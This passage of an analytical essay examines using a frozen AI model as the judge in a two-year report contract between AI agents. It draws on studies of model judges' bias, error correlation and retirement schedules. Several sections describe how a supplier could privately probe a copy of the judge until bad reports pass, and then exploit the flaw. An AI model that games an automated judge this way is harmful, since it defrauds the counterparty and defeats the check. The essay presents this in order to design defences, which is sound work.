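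Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that fixing the procedure can make it harder to defend the reading as correct. Anyone can make a method consistent by always using the same model and settings, but each arbitrary choice raises the question of why that model, with those settings, should reveal what the words mean. They also deny that predictability makes a method legitimate, since a rule that always favoured the party with the longer name would be easy to apply and perfectly predictable without being a method of interpretation.

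They are concerned with courts, which impose decisions on people who never chose the method. Two companies can agree to use an arbitrary method because it is convenient. But the buyer in the report contract is paying for sound reports, and under the longer-name rule, a supplier with the longer name could deliver 12,000 blank pages and collect $480,000. The companies therefore need some evidence that S's verdicts depend on the quality of the reports.

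### The dispute over ground truth

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that no experiment can provide that kind of evidence for legal interpretation, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Ground truth is an independently known right answer against which a method can be checked. A researcher can compare a model's readings with dictionaries, surveys or judges' opinions, but each of these is another attempt to find the meaning.

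Arbel and Hoffman quote this objection and designed their experiment to answer it. They hid contract terms that the parties had negotiated and signed, so they knew the right answers in advance. In one contract, a talent agency had booked a rapper's European tour, and the hidden sentence determined whether the agency kept its commission if a show did not take place. Readers chose one of four answers to a question about a short dispute, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 465 members of the public who took part were right 55% of the time, close to the lawyers' 59% but far below the models' 88%.

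The models relied heavily on knowing what such contracts usually contain. They still guessed right 68% of the time when the researchers withheld the contract. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other party, accuracy fell to 60%. In a larger test on 119 recent contracts, the models recovered 94% of the hidden clauses that followed the usual market or legal rule, but about 60% of those that reversed it. Arbel and Hoffman treat that split as suggestive because a model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual.

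This partly answers the objection by showing that a model can use one document to recover something the parties decided, and can do so better than lawyers. It does not show that the model can settle what the parties' words mean once everyone can see them.

One of the test contracts shows why. A tea company told its bottle supplier that it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause let the supplier charge for stock it held because of a forecast, and for stock it had held for more than three months. In two of the four answers, the tea company had to pay, in one because of the forecast and in the other because of the long storage. Arbel and Hoffman count only the first as correct. In a footnote they call the other "tempting", admit that the clause's grammar is awkward, and explain why they prefer their reading. Even with the full text, they had to interpret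 the clause to write the answer key.

Arbel and Hoffman also acknowledge that their experiment covers terms the parties had agreed on and provides little evidence about points the parties disagreed on or did not want a court to fill in. They guess that such points make up most live disputes. The models also did much worse on hard disputes. In an exploratory test on 145 newly filed agreements, Arbel and Hoffman asked models which side should win. On disputes that other models mostly got wrong without the contract, showing the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is about as accurate as a coin toss. Those disputes were picked for their difficulty, but two agents most need an interpreter when a dispute is difficult.

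The two companies can borrow the experiment's method to create their own ground truth, although the experiment did not test models on judging reports. Before signing, each could mark the same 200 old reports "pass" or "fail" without seeing the other's marks, and then have S judge them. If the companies agree on 184 reports and S gives the same answer on 175 of those, S matches their shared view 95% of the time. The companies disagree on the other 16, so whatever S decides about those, one company will think it wrong. They can discuss the 16 before signing or knowingly leave them to S. The test would measure how well S applies the standard both companies want, though it would not establish the legal meaning of "material".

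### When facts, words or agents change

A test at signing covers only the kinds of report that exist then. Suppose in month ten, a widely used database starts to publish forecasts in the column where it used to publish actual revenue. Reports that copy the column now present predictions as results. Nobody had seen this error when S was trained, so S could not have learned to look for it.

A pinned S can still be given new facts. If the evidence file includes a notice about the change to the database, S can apply the old standard to the new error, because a forecast presented as a result is a wrong figure by any standard. This works only if somebody spots the problem, the contract allows the notice into the file, and S gives the notice enough weight. The last condition is uncertain. Arbel and Hoffman found their models "excessively obstinate" when a rewritten contract reversed the usual deal.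 They tested contract terms, but a model could also keep relying on what it learned about a database.

A change in how people use a word is harder to handle, because no single fact added to the file settles the matter. Suppose that by month 12, lenders have begun to reject any report that does not disclose which figures an AI system estimated. The estimates may all be accurate. At signing, few people would have called the omission an error, but a year later most of the buyer's customers call it a material error.

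Whether the contract should follow them depends on what the buyer agreed to pay for. If it agreed to pay $40 for a report that met the standard of the day it signed, S should keep passing these reports, and the buyer should offer more money if it wants the disclosure. If it agreed to pay for reports that lenders could use on delivery, passing these reports would make it pay for useless ones. Pinning can serve either purpose. For the second, the agents can prompt S to judge whether a lender would rely on the report on the day it arrives, and add the lenders' current requirements to the evidence file, so that the standard can change while the interpreter stays frozen. If they prompt S to judge only whether errors are "material", S will probably apply the sense that the word had in its training text, which neither company will have chosen deliberately.

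Both companies are also likely to move their agents to newer models several times in 24 months, and the newer models' interpretation of "material error" may drift away from S's. S would then reject some reports that the supplier's agent considers sound. The agent can prevent this by running S on each draft before delivery. The contract still works, but the agents now depend on checking drafts against S because they no longer share its interpretation.

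If both agents drift in the same direction, S will seem wrong to both, and the companies can agree to replace it. If only one agent drifts, pinning protects the company whose expectations have stayed the same. If both drift in different directions, S becomes more useful than it was at signing, because it is the only standard that both companies have accepted.

Contract law offers little help with the last two cases. Hoffman concedes that his and Arbel's work does not extend easily to contracts made only by AI agents, because lawyers lack a way to discuss agreements that don't rest on human social understandings. The people at the two companies may never have considered whether a missing source is material, and the models that negotiated the contract may no longer be in use, so there might be no original intention for S to recover. Its verdict would bind the companies because they agreed to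 accept it, whether or not it matched what anyone meant.

### Fixed and evolving readings in human agreements

People who write agreements with each other face the same choice between a fixed and an evolving reading, and lenders have a well-developed way to fix the reading. A business loan usually includes covenants, which are promises by the borrower to keep certain financial ratios within limits. The ratios are calculated from the borrower's accounts, which in the United States follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Standard-setters revise GAAP from time to time, and a revision can push a borrower over a limit even though its business hasn't changed.

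This became a practical concern when American accounting rules began requiring companies to put most operating leases on the balance sheet, from 2019 for listed companies. Suppose a covenant limits a borrower's liabilities to three times its yearly earnings. The borrower earns $20 million and has liabilities of $50 million, a ratio of 2.5. If the new rule adds $15 million of leases, the ratio rises to 3.25 and the borrower breaches the covenant, even though it has not borrowed any more money.

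Many loan agreements prevent this with a "frozen GAAP" clause. In a common version, the covenants follow current accounting rules until a revision would affect a ratio. Either side can then ask to renegotiate the limit, and until they agree, the borrower keeps calculating the ratio under the old rules. The parties freeze the old rules because they chose the number three with those rules in mind, just as the supplier agreed to $40 with S's standard in mind. They do this even though the lender may well think the new rules describe the business better. The clause also means that the borrower has to publish accounts under one set of rules and calculate its covenant ratios under another.

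The International Court of Justice took the opposite approach in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009). An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate it "con objetos de comercio". Costa Rica wanted to take tourists along the river, but Nicaragua argued that the phrase covered only goods for trade, and that "comercio" in 1858 did not include services such as carrying passengers.

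The Court read the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce" and held that commerce now covered carrying passengers, including tourists. It accepted that interpretation aims at what the parties intended when they made the treaty, but reasoned that parties who use a generic term in a treaty meant to last indefinitely or for a very long time must know that the term's meaning is likely to change. The Court therefore presumes that they intended the term to follow the change. On this view, an evolving reading is faithful to the original agreement.

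Judge Skotnikov rejected that presumption in this case but reached the same result on tourism, because the two states' later practice showed that they accepted it. A pinned interpreter could take account of such practice only if the parties put evidence of it in the file. For example, if the buyer had paid without complaint for 3,000 reports with missing sources, S's ruling could not reflect that unless somebody included it in the file.

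The report contract falls between the loan and the treaty. A loan covenant attaches a negotiated number to a technical definition and usually lasts a few years, while the treaty attached a permanent right to an ordinary word. "Material errors" is as general as "commerce", but the contract has a fixed price and ends after 24 months, so a frozen reading suits it better. The treaty presumption does not govern contracts between companies, but its reasoning would favour an evolving reading if the same two agents agreed to exchange reports indefinitely. To keep S's original standard in such an agreement, they should state that both the standard and the model are fixed.

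## Flaws that stay in the frozen model

Pinning S preserves its mistakes as well as its standard. If S passes a certain kind of bad report at signing, it will keep passing such reports for 24 months, even if its maker corrects the problem in a new version within weeks. The buyer's loss depends on whether the mistakes are random, are biased towards one side, or can be triggered deliberately.

### Random error, a steady lean and manipulation

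An error is random when nobody can tell in advance which reports it will affect. If 1% of all deliveries are bad reports that S passes by chance, the buyer pays for about 120 of them over the contract and loses $4,800. The number of such reports would rarely fall below 98 or rise above 142, so the buyer can budget for the loss. Freezing S makes little difference here, because a newer model would also make random errors, though perhaps fewer.

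A lean is an error that goes the same way every time, as when S passes every report with a missing source. It does not even out over 12,000 reports, and running S again does not reveal it. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. In one test, each model chose the better of two answers, then saw the same answers in the opposite order. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open-weight model Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeating their own verdicts. Yet one favoured the same position about 63% of the time and the other about 69%, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Freezing a model preserves its lean, but parties who measured the lean at signing can continue to rely on that measurement.

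Manipulation means shaping the evidence so that S gets the answer wrong. The supplier writes the reports, so it has an opportunity with every delivery. If it also has its own copy of S, it can try out drafts in private until it finds a kind of bad report that passes, and the buyer sees only the drafts that worked. (Whoever hosts S may have similar private access.)

Freezing makes manipulation more dangerous because a supplier that finds a weakness in month six can still exploit it in month 24. Even if researchers publish the weakness and the maker fixes it in a later version, the contract still uses the old one. A floating reference, which follows the latest version, doesn't guarantee safety, since a new version can keep old weaknesses and add others, but the supplier would have to check after each release that its trick still worked.

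### How often model judges are wrong

No one seems to have published error rates for a frozen interpreter over a long agreement. The nearest evidence comes from prediction markets. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) studied 259 disputed questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market where UMA token holders vote on disputes. They gave five models web search and told them to use only information from before the vote. They asked each model each question three times and took the majority answer as its verdict.

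| Model | Verdict agreed with UMA's vote | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The search version of GPT-4o was fairly consistent but agreed with the vote least often, which is another sign that a model can be consistent without being correct.

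These percentages measure agreement with a vote, and the vote may be wrong. UMA's voters decided that Ukraine's president had not worn a suit, so a model that agreed with the news outlets that he had would be counted as wrong. Disputed markets are also unusually hard, so the percentages are weak evidence of how S would do on an ordinary report, though they are more relevant to the few reports that the agents would argue over.

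*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), a Yale thesis, tests models against a less contested standard, the outcomes on Kalshi, an American prediction market whose staff settle each question from sources named in advance. The thesis used 1,189 questions from markets that closed after April 2025, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the outcome in training. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model received the same file of up to ten web sources for each question. The thesis calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in its text and GPT-4o in its tables. Each model alone was right 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 59% for answering "no" to every question.

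Accuracy varied widely by subject. The best combination of the three models was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, from Chainlink, a firm that supplies outside data to blockchains, describes a test on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. According to Kota, Chainlink's system was right on 99.7% of sports outcomes and 84.3% of political ones, but the test did not exclude events that the model might have learned about in training.

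Newer models do better. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o (2024) chose correctly on 67% of 350 items with objectively correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) on 96%. But models ranked differently on different tests. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 at matching human preferences and 20th on the items with correct answers. A good general score is therefore weak evidence about how S will judge business reports.

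In all of these tests, nobody was trying to fool the judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found models a workable alternative to human evaluators for basic checks of quality and security, but did not test whether they could withstand a malicious attack. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) summarises a study of deliberate exploitation, in which programs that gave the same output every time won surprisingly often on some tests with automatic judges.

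*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) altered the material given to judge models and found no model robust on every test. The models did well on two sets of safety judgments but less well on a set that asked them to choose among several grades, probably because of the extra grades. This is a reason to ask S for a plain pass or fail. None of this work measures how long a determined supplier would need to find a weakness in a model it could study for two years.

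### What a late discovery costs

The buyer's loss from bad reports that pass is:

loss = $40 × 500 × months × share of deliveries that are bad and pass

Suppose that in the first six months, 1% of deliveries are bad reports that pass. The buyer pays for 30 of them and loses $1,200. The supplier's agent then finds a weakness in the frozen model and uses it to raise that share to 20%. Over the remaining 18 months, the buyer pays for 1,800 bad reports and loses $72,000.

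If the companies replace S after one month at 20%, and the share returns to 1%, the buyer loses $4,000 in that month and $3,400 over the next 17. The later loss is then $7,400 instead of $72,000.

The calculation treats a bad report as worth nothing, but it could be worse than nothing if the buyer makes a loan because of it. The calculation also assumes that the buyer notices the weakness within a month and that the replacement doesn't share it. Each extra month of delay costs another $3,800, because the buyer loses $4,000 in that month instead of $200.

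### When it is enough to be predictable

Hall's claim that a model need only be predictable works well for a flaw that both companies know about. If the buyer expects 1% of deliveries to be bad reports that pass, it can offer $39.60 per report instead of $40, so that 500 reports cost what 495 sound ones are worth. It could even accept 20% bad reports if the price were $32 per report.

Gensyn, a company with its own design for AI judges, takes the claim further in its blog post *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* by imagining a potato as the judge. A potato can't tell whether it will rain, but its answer doesn't depend on who has bet how much, so in that respect it resists manipulation better than a vote of token holders. Gensyn grants that the potato lacks other crucial properties.

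The potato is a fair judge of bets on the weather partly because the people betting can't make it rain. But the supplier writes the reports that S judges, so it can exploit a flaw in S even when both companies know about it. Suppose they know that S ignores missing sources, and set the price on the assumption that one report in ten will lack them. Once the contract is signed, the supplier can save money by leaving the sources out of every report. A fair price has to reflect the reports the supplier will write once it can profit from the flaw.

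Hall's claim fails when one company discovers the flaw after signing. In month seven, a fair price would be $32, but only the supplier knows this, and the buyer keeps paying $39.60. The supplier can profit from the weakness because it can predict S perfectly.

The buyer could ask for a discount in advance to cover this risk. If it estimates a 10% chance that the supplier will find such a weakness in month six, its expected extra loss is a tenth of $68,400, or 57 cents a report. A discount of that size would cover the risk on average, but it wouldn't discourage the supplier from looking for a weakness. A supplier that had already found one would gladly accept the discount, while an honest supplier might refuse the deal, so the risk among suppliers who sign could be well above 10%.

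Hall's position is more moderate than the slogan. In his article for a16z crypto, he also asks for reasonable accuracy and warns that "systematic errors or obvious mistakes will destroy credibility". He names two ways to manipulate a frozen model, corrupting the sources it reads and poisoning its training data long in advance, and he considers both costly. Planting a story in a major newspaper is expensive, but in the report contract the supplier can corrupt the main source for the cost of writing a report.

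### Testing before signing

Before signing, the companies can hire people or run agents to try to get bad reports past S. This doesn't reduce stability, because S isn't binding yet and they can still choose another model.

The test has to include enough bad reports. If 190 of 200 old reports are sound, a model that passes everything will agree with the companies 95% of the time. Norman and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

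κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the model that passes everything, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 95%, so κ is zero. On a widely used test of human preferences, a judge with 85% agreement had a κ of only about 0.48. Even if S caught all ten bad reports in the companies' sample, it might still miss up to 26% of such reports in future (at 95% confidence). To bring that limit down to 1.5%, the companies would need a sample with about 200 bad reports, and S would have to catch them all.

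Hostile testing also has to stop, while the supplier can keep searching after signing. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 uncovers a serious weakness. A test with 2,000 attempts would have an 18% chance of finding one, but a supplier that later made 100,000 private attempts would almost certainly succeed. The companies should therefore treat a clean result as evidence only that S has no weaknesses that are easy to find. The buyer should run some of the tests itself, because the supplier gains by keeping quiet about anything it finds.

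They can also test the wording of the contract, since a clearer contract leaves S fewer hard questions. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a post in Hall's newsletter Free Systems, describes an attempt to predict disputes from the rules of prediction markets. GPT-4.1 graded about 10,000 sets of rules on ten possible defects, and a second program learned from past disputes which grades mattered. Given a disputed market and an undisputed one, the program picked the disputed one about three times in four. The strongest warning signs were a vague central question, an unclear name and a missing source.

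Wen and colleagues got much weaker results when they showed models a few examples and asked directly which markets would end in dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Free Systems' grader may have done better because it learned from thousands of real disputes, although Free Systems concedes that it might have memorized some of the famous ones. An agent that simply asks a model whether the draft is clear should probably not rely much on the answer.

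### Limits on what the supplier can submit

Recording each verdict stops the supplier from resubmitting a report until it passes and from using the contract's own requests for practice, but the supplier can still practice on a private copy. The companies can reduce what the supplier gains from practice by restricting the evidence file. They might require figures, sources and conclusions in separate fields with a maximum length, and have somebody other than the supplier fetch the firm's accounts. Hall similarly recommends using several independent sources rather than a single one that a trader could corrupt.

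These limits leave S's reading of "material" unchanged, but they can make its verdicts less accurate. One question in Kota's test was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the file's ten articles about the season's hosts mentioned him, so all three models answered "no". The models had read the file correctly, and a fuller one would have given them the answer. In the report contract, a rule against late additions could keep out a planted document, but also the notice that a database had started publishing forecasts as revenue. A reasonable compromise would be to admit a new document if both agents accept it or if it comes from a source on an agreed list.

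Formal enforcement doesn't remove the need for such limits. In the travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues, the system checks a hotel's recorded rating but not the photos behind it. If flattering photos earn a poor hotel a rating of 8, the booking satisfies the contract and the proof succeeds.

### Panels of models

The companies could pin several models and follow the majority. If three models were each right 82% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 91% of the time. The best of Kota's three models was right 82.4% of the time. Majority vote raised this to only 82.9%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 83.4%.

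The panel added so little because its members failed on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they match exactly. One question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, and the correct answer was "yes". All three models worked out the figures but answered "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

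Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the problem with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine models, which came from seven families, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the figure above 2.6. Three other studies had similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined judges that choose between two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) examined judges of product labels for online shops. Arbel and Hoffman found an average correlation of 0.54 among the six models that predicted hidden contract terms. By the same formula, those six are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges.

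| Study | Judges in the panel | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |
| Arbel and Hoffman | 6 | 1.6 |

A panel can still outperform each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. Kohli's panel beat the best single model by only 0.2 percentage points on one set of questions, and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. But companies don't know at signing which model will turn out best, and a panel protects them from picking a poor one. They should choose models from different makers, because errors in *SynthAVE* were less correlated across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53).

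A panel's unanimous answer is less reliable than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they would have been right 99.99% of the time if they had been independent. Arbel and Hoffman's six models all missed the same five contracts out of 119, and all six chose the same wrong answer on two of those. According to a model-assisted check, the hidden clause in each of the five reversed the usual market or legal rule, so using a panel doesn't fix the models' weakness on unusual terms. An agreement that relies on a panel also needs a fallback, because the panel may not reach a majority, as happened on eight of Arbel and Hoffman's contracts.

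Letting the models discuss a case does not seem to help. In a version of Kota's system where each model read the others' reasoning before giving a final answer, accuracy was 76.1%, and the system got about 80 fewer questions right than the simple majority vote. By the thesis's own count, only 88 answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. This doesn't support Kota's explanation that confident models led the others to abandon correct answers. Most of the drop must have another cause, perhaps a difference in the prompts.

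These studies measure mistakes that nobody tried to cause, so they don't show whether a trick that works on S would also work on the rest of a panel. The supplier would at least need a trick that works on a majority of the models, but it can practise on every model it can get. A panel is as stable as a single frozen model if all its members are pinned. Arbel and Hoffman say that a panel provides "contestability and replication rather than independent verification", and they would treat disagreement among the models as a reason for closer scrutiny.

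### Appeals for obvious error

That scrutiny could come from a human reviewer. Kota tested how well agreement and confidence identify the cases that need human review. When the three models agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.9% of the time, but only 47% of the questions met both conditions. When the models split two to one, the majority was right 58% of the time. Sending only split decisions to people would have meant reviewing 18% of the questions.

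Looking for disagreement between the models misses the errors they all share. Kota's majority got roughly 203 questions wrong, and the models were unanimous on about 114 of them. An appeal can catch some of these shared errors because the buyer reads the reports and has a reason to complain.

If a reviewer can overturn on appeal any verdict that seems wrong, the reviewer's understanding of "material" governs the contract rather than S's, and the companies lose the consistency they pinned S to get. To avoid this, they can limit appeals to errors that a reviewer can establish from the evidence file without deciding what "material" means. For example, they could allow an appeal if a report covers the wrong firm or gives revenue of $41 million when the accounts show $4.1 million, but not if the dispute is over whether $4.1 million is close enough to $4.14 million.

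A human review costs as much as the $40 report, so the loser should pay for it. Even then, appealing each verdict separately works better for five wrong verdicts a month than for the 100 that would follow if the supplier exploited a weakness. The companies need a way to deal with those 100 together.

### Repair clauses

A repair clause specifies when the companies may change S, what they may change and what happens to verdicts already given. Among the remedies for a weakness discovered after signing, it limits the loss the most but also reduces stability the most.

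The clause needs a trigger that neither company controls. Otherwise, the buyer could claim a flaw whenever it wanted a stricter model. An independent reviewer could check 20 random reports a month for $800, and the clause could apply if S had wrongly passed three or more of them. If 20% of deliveries were bad reports that passed, the check would detect the problem within one month 79% of the time and within two months 96% of the time. If the share stayed at 1%, the chance of a false alarm over the 24 months would be about 2.4%.

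The companies should change as little as possible. If the weakness affects a recognisable kind of report, they can send those reports to a human and leave the rest to S. Even a small change to the prompt could alter verdicts on unrelated reports, because models are so sensitive to wording.

Replacing S is the most disruptive repair. Newer versions of the models that Norman and colleagues tested were usually more accurate, but some favoured one position more strongly. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, accuracy on the items with correct answers rose from 75% to 81%, while the share of choices for the favoured position rose from about 55% to 58%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such bias, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a small one. The disputes at Lemon also showed that a new version can shift the outcome for one side.

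The clause could therefore require a replacement to reproduce S's verdicts on an agreed set of earlier reports, except where those verdicts came from the flaw. This comparison needs more than one overall score. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) separates a judge's accuracy from its biases, how far its errors overlap with other judges' errors, and how easily people can audit it. The companies could check each of these before accepting a new model.

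The buyer and supplier also have to decide whether to reopen old verdicts. If the supplier keeps the $4,000 from the month it exploited the flaw, it profits even when the buyer catches it quickly. Requiring a refund for every bad report that passed because of the flaw would remove that profit, and the buyer wouldn't have to prove that the supplier acted deliberately. An honest supplier could then owe refunds because of S's mistakes, so the clause might limit refunds to the two months before the trigger.

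The supplier also gains from delay, because it earns money from the weakness while the companies argue about what should replace S. At signing, the clause should already name the replacement or the person who will choose it. It should also require human review of all affected reports until the change takes effect.

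## What happens when the provider retires the snapshot

Even if nobody finds a flaw in S, the two companies can lose it, because its maker is not a party to their contract and can stop running it. AI companies do this routinely and call it retiring a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to make room for new ones.

### Four states of an old model

The provider of an old snapshot may offer it to everyone, offer it to some customers, store it without running it, or delete it. The report contract requires 500 new verdicts a month, and S can produce them only while somebody runs it, so storing the weights is not enough.

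If the provider offers S only to some customers, the contract works as long as the account that submits the reports keeps its access. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. On its cloud service, Google blocks new access to a model a month before retirement. OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Under rules like these, two companies that had used S since signing could keep using it, but a reviewer they hired in month 15 might not be able to run S to check its verdicts.

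Anthropic has committed to "long-term preservation of model weights" and "hopes" to make past models publicly available again. The commitment doesn't cover running the models for outsiders, and a request to a retired Claude model returns an error. For the report contract, a stored model is therefore as useless as a deleted one until Anthropic makes it available again. Storage could still allow a disputed verdict to be rerun years later, if Anthropic cooperates and has also kept the tokenizer and the software. The retirement schedules of OpenAI and Google contain no similar pledge.

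### How long snapshots last

The table shows how long each of 15 snapshots released in 2025 and 2026 was, or will be, available through its maker's own API, the interface that lets programs use a model. The dates come from Anthropic, from OpenAI and from Google's *Gemini deprecations*. Those for Google's latest retirements come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

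| Snapshot | Released | Ends | Months available | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 14 | 60 days |
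| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 | 92 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 | 183 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | 183 days |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 | 182 days |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 | 182 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 | 103 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 | 29 days |
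| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 5 | none |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 2 | none |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 2 | 14 days |

None of the 15 snapshots would have lasted through a 24-month contract, even one signed on the day the snapshot was released. GPT-4.1 came closest, at 21 months, and Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted only 56 days. Agents that sign later have less time before the snapshot is retired. Two agents that chose GPT-4.1 six months after its release would have had only 15 months.

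The score of zero out of 15 is partly due to timing, because the table contains only models with a retirement date, and a 2025 model that will last well over two years doesn't have one yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both from 2025, are still available through their makers' APIs. Models from 2024 are a fairer test. The three companies' schedules give end dates for 13 of them, and four lasted at least 24 months: Claude Haiku 3, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o. The true share may be lower, because OpenAI's schedule lists only upcoming shutdowns and so omits any 2024 models it has already withdrawn.

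Anthropic gives each active model a date before which it does not expect to retire it, usually a year after release. These dates have been good forecasts. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on the date listed in an earlier edition of its *Model deprecations*, Opus 4 a month after its listed date, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 about two months after theirs. Claude Opus 5.5, whose date is 22 September 2027, will probably last 12 to 14 months after release.

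It is less reassuring when a provider lists no shutdown date. In June 2026, Google's schedule had no shutdown date for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google replaced the model four months later. In September, Google announced that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated (its term for models it plans to withdraw) and would continue "until further notice". It gave notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash 45 days later.

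Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and does not explain why. A company that relies on the six-month promise could therefore have half the time it expects to find a replacement.

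A provider can also retire a model from some of its products and keep it in others. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, on 14 October 2026 but remain in the API. OpenAI's API notices up to 10 November list a shutdown date of 1 February 2027 for the model's cybersecurity preview, but none for GPT-5.5 itself. So far, agents that use GPT-5.5 through the API would not be affected, but a person who checked verdicts by pasting reports into ChatGPT would need another way to reach the model.

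Different services also set different retirement dates for the same model. Amazon Bedrock, for example, sets its own for Claude models. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash for cloud customers on 16 November, more than five weeks after Google had replaced both for developers. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user found a retirement date of 20 October 2026 on one Google page and no date on another. The report contract should therefore name the service as well as the snapshot.

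Retirement also makes published tests of a model less useful. Wen and colleagues tested five models on disputed prediction markets. One of them, the search version of GPT-4o, was due to shut down on 23 July 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Two others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ended in November, and GPT-4o, which ends in January 2027. By then, companies that picked one of these three for its score will need another model, and nobody will be able to repeat the test on the retired model through the provider's ordinary service.

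### Retired names that still return verdicts

When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so the agents know at once that S is gone. Google instead redirects requests for some retired models to another model. Since 8 October 2026, it has sent every request for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It has done the same with requests for gemini-2.5-pro since 1 December, charging gemini-3.8-flash prices.

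Redirecting the old name to a new model helps most customers, because their software keeps working. For the report contract, it's worse than an error, because the agents would go on receiving verdicts from a model that neither company had tested. The pinned name would have become a floating reference without an amendment to the contract. If the new model failed reports with missing sources, the supplier might blame its own work for weeks before it suspected the interpreter.

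The agents can watch the provider's announcements and also test S directly. Suppose they resubmit 20 old reports each morning and compare the verdicts with the recorded ones. If S always gives the same verdict on the same file, one changed verdict is enough to raise the alarm. If a replacement disagrees with S on 11% of reports, the chance that it changes at least one of the 20 is:

1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 0.90

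The 20 should include borderline reports, because a replacement model is more likely to give a different verdict on those. The contract can state that verdicts from a different model don't count, so that any given between the switch and its discovery aren't binding.

### Lost settings and short interruptions

The provider can also keep the snapshot but withdraw something else the contract has fixed. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature. Earlier versions accept the setting for older models, but accept only the default value for Claude 4.7 and later. A contract that pins a snapshot at temperature zero should therefore also pin an API version that allows it, and the contract will stop working if Anthropic withdraws that version.

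OpenAI scheduled its service for stored, reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. If the companies identified their prompt only by its reference number in that service, they would lose the wording when it closed. They can avoid this by putting the full text in the contract.

S can also become temporarily unavailable. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 and then became unavailable for about 18 days. Anthropic now lists it as active until at least 9 June 2027, but a retirement schedule doesn't predict interruptions. An 18-day interruption would leave about 300 reports without verdicts and $12,000 unpaid.

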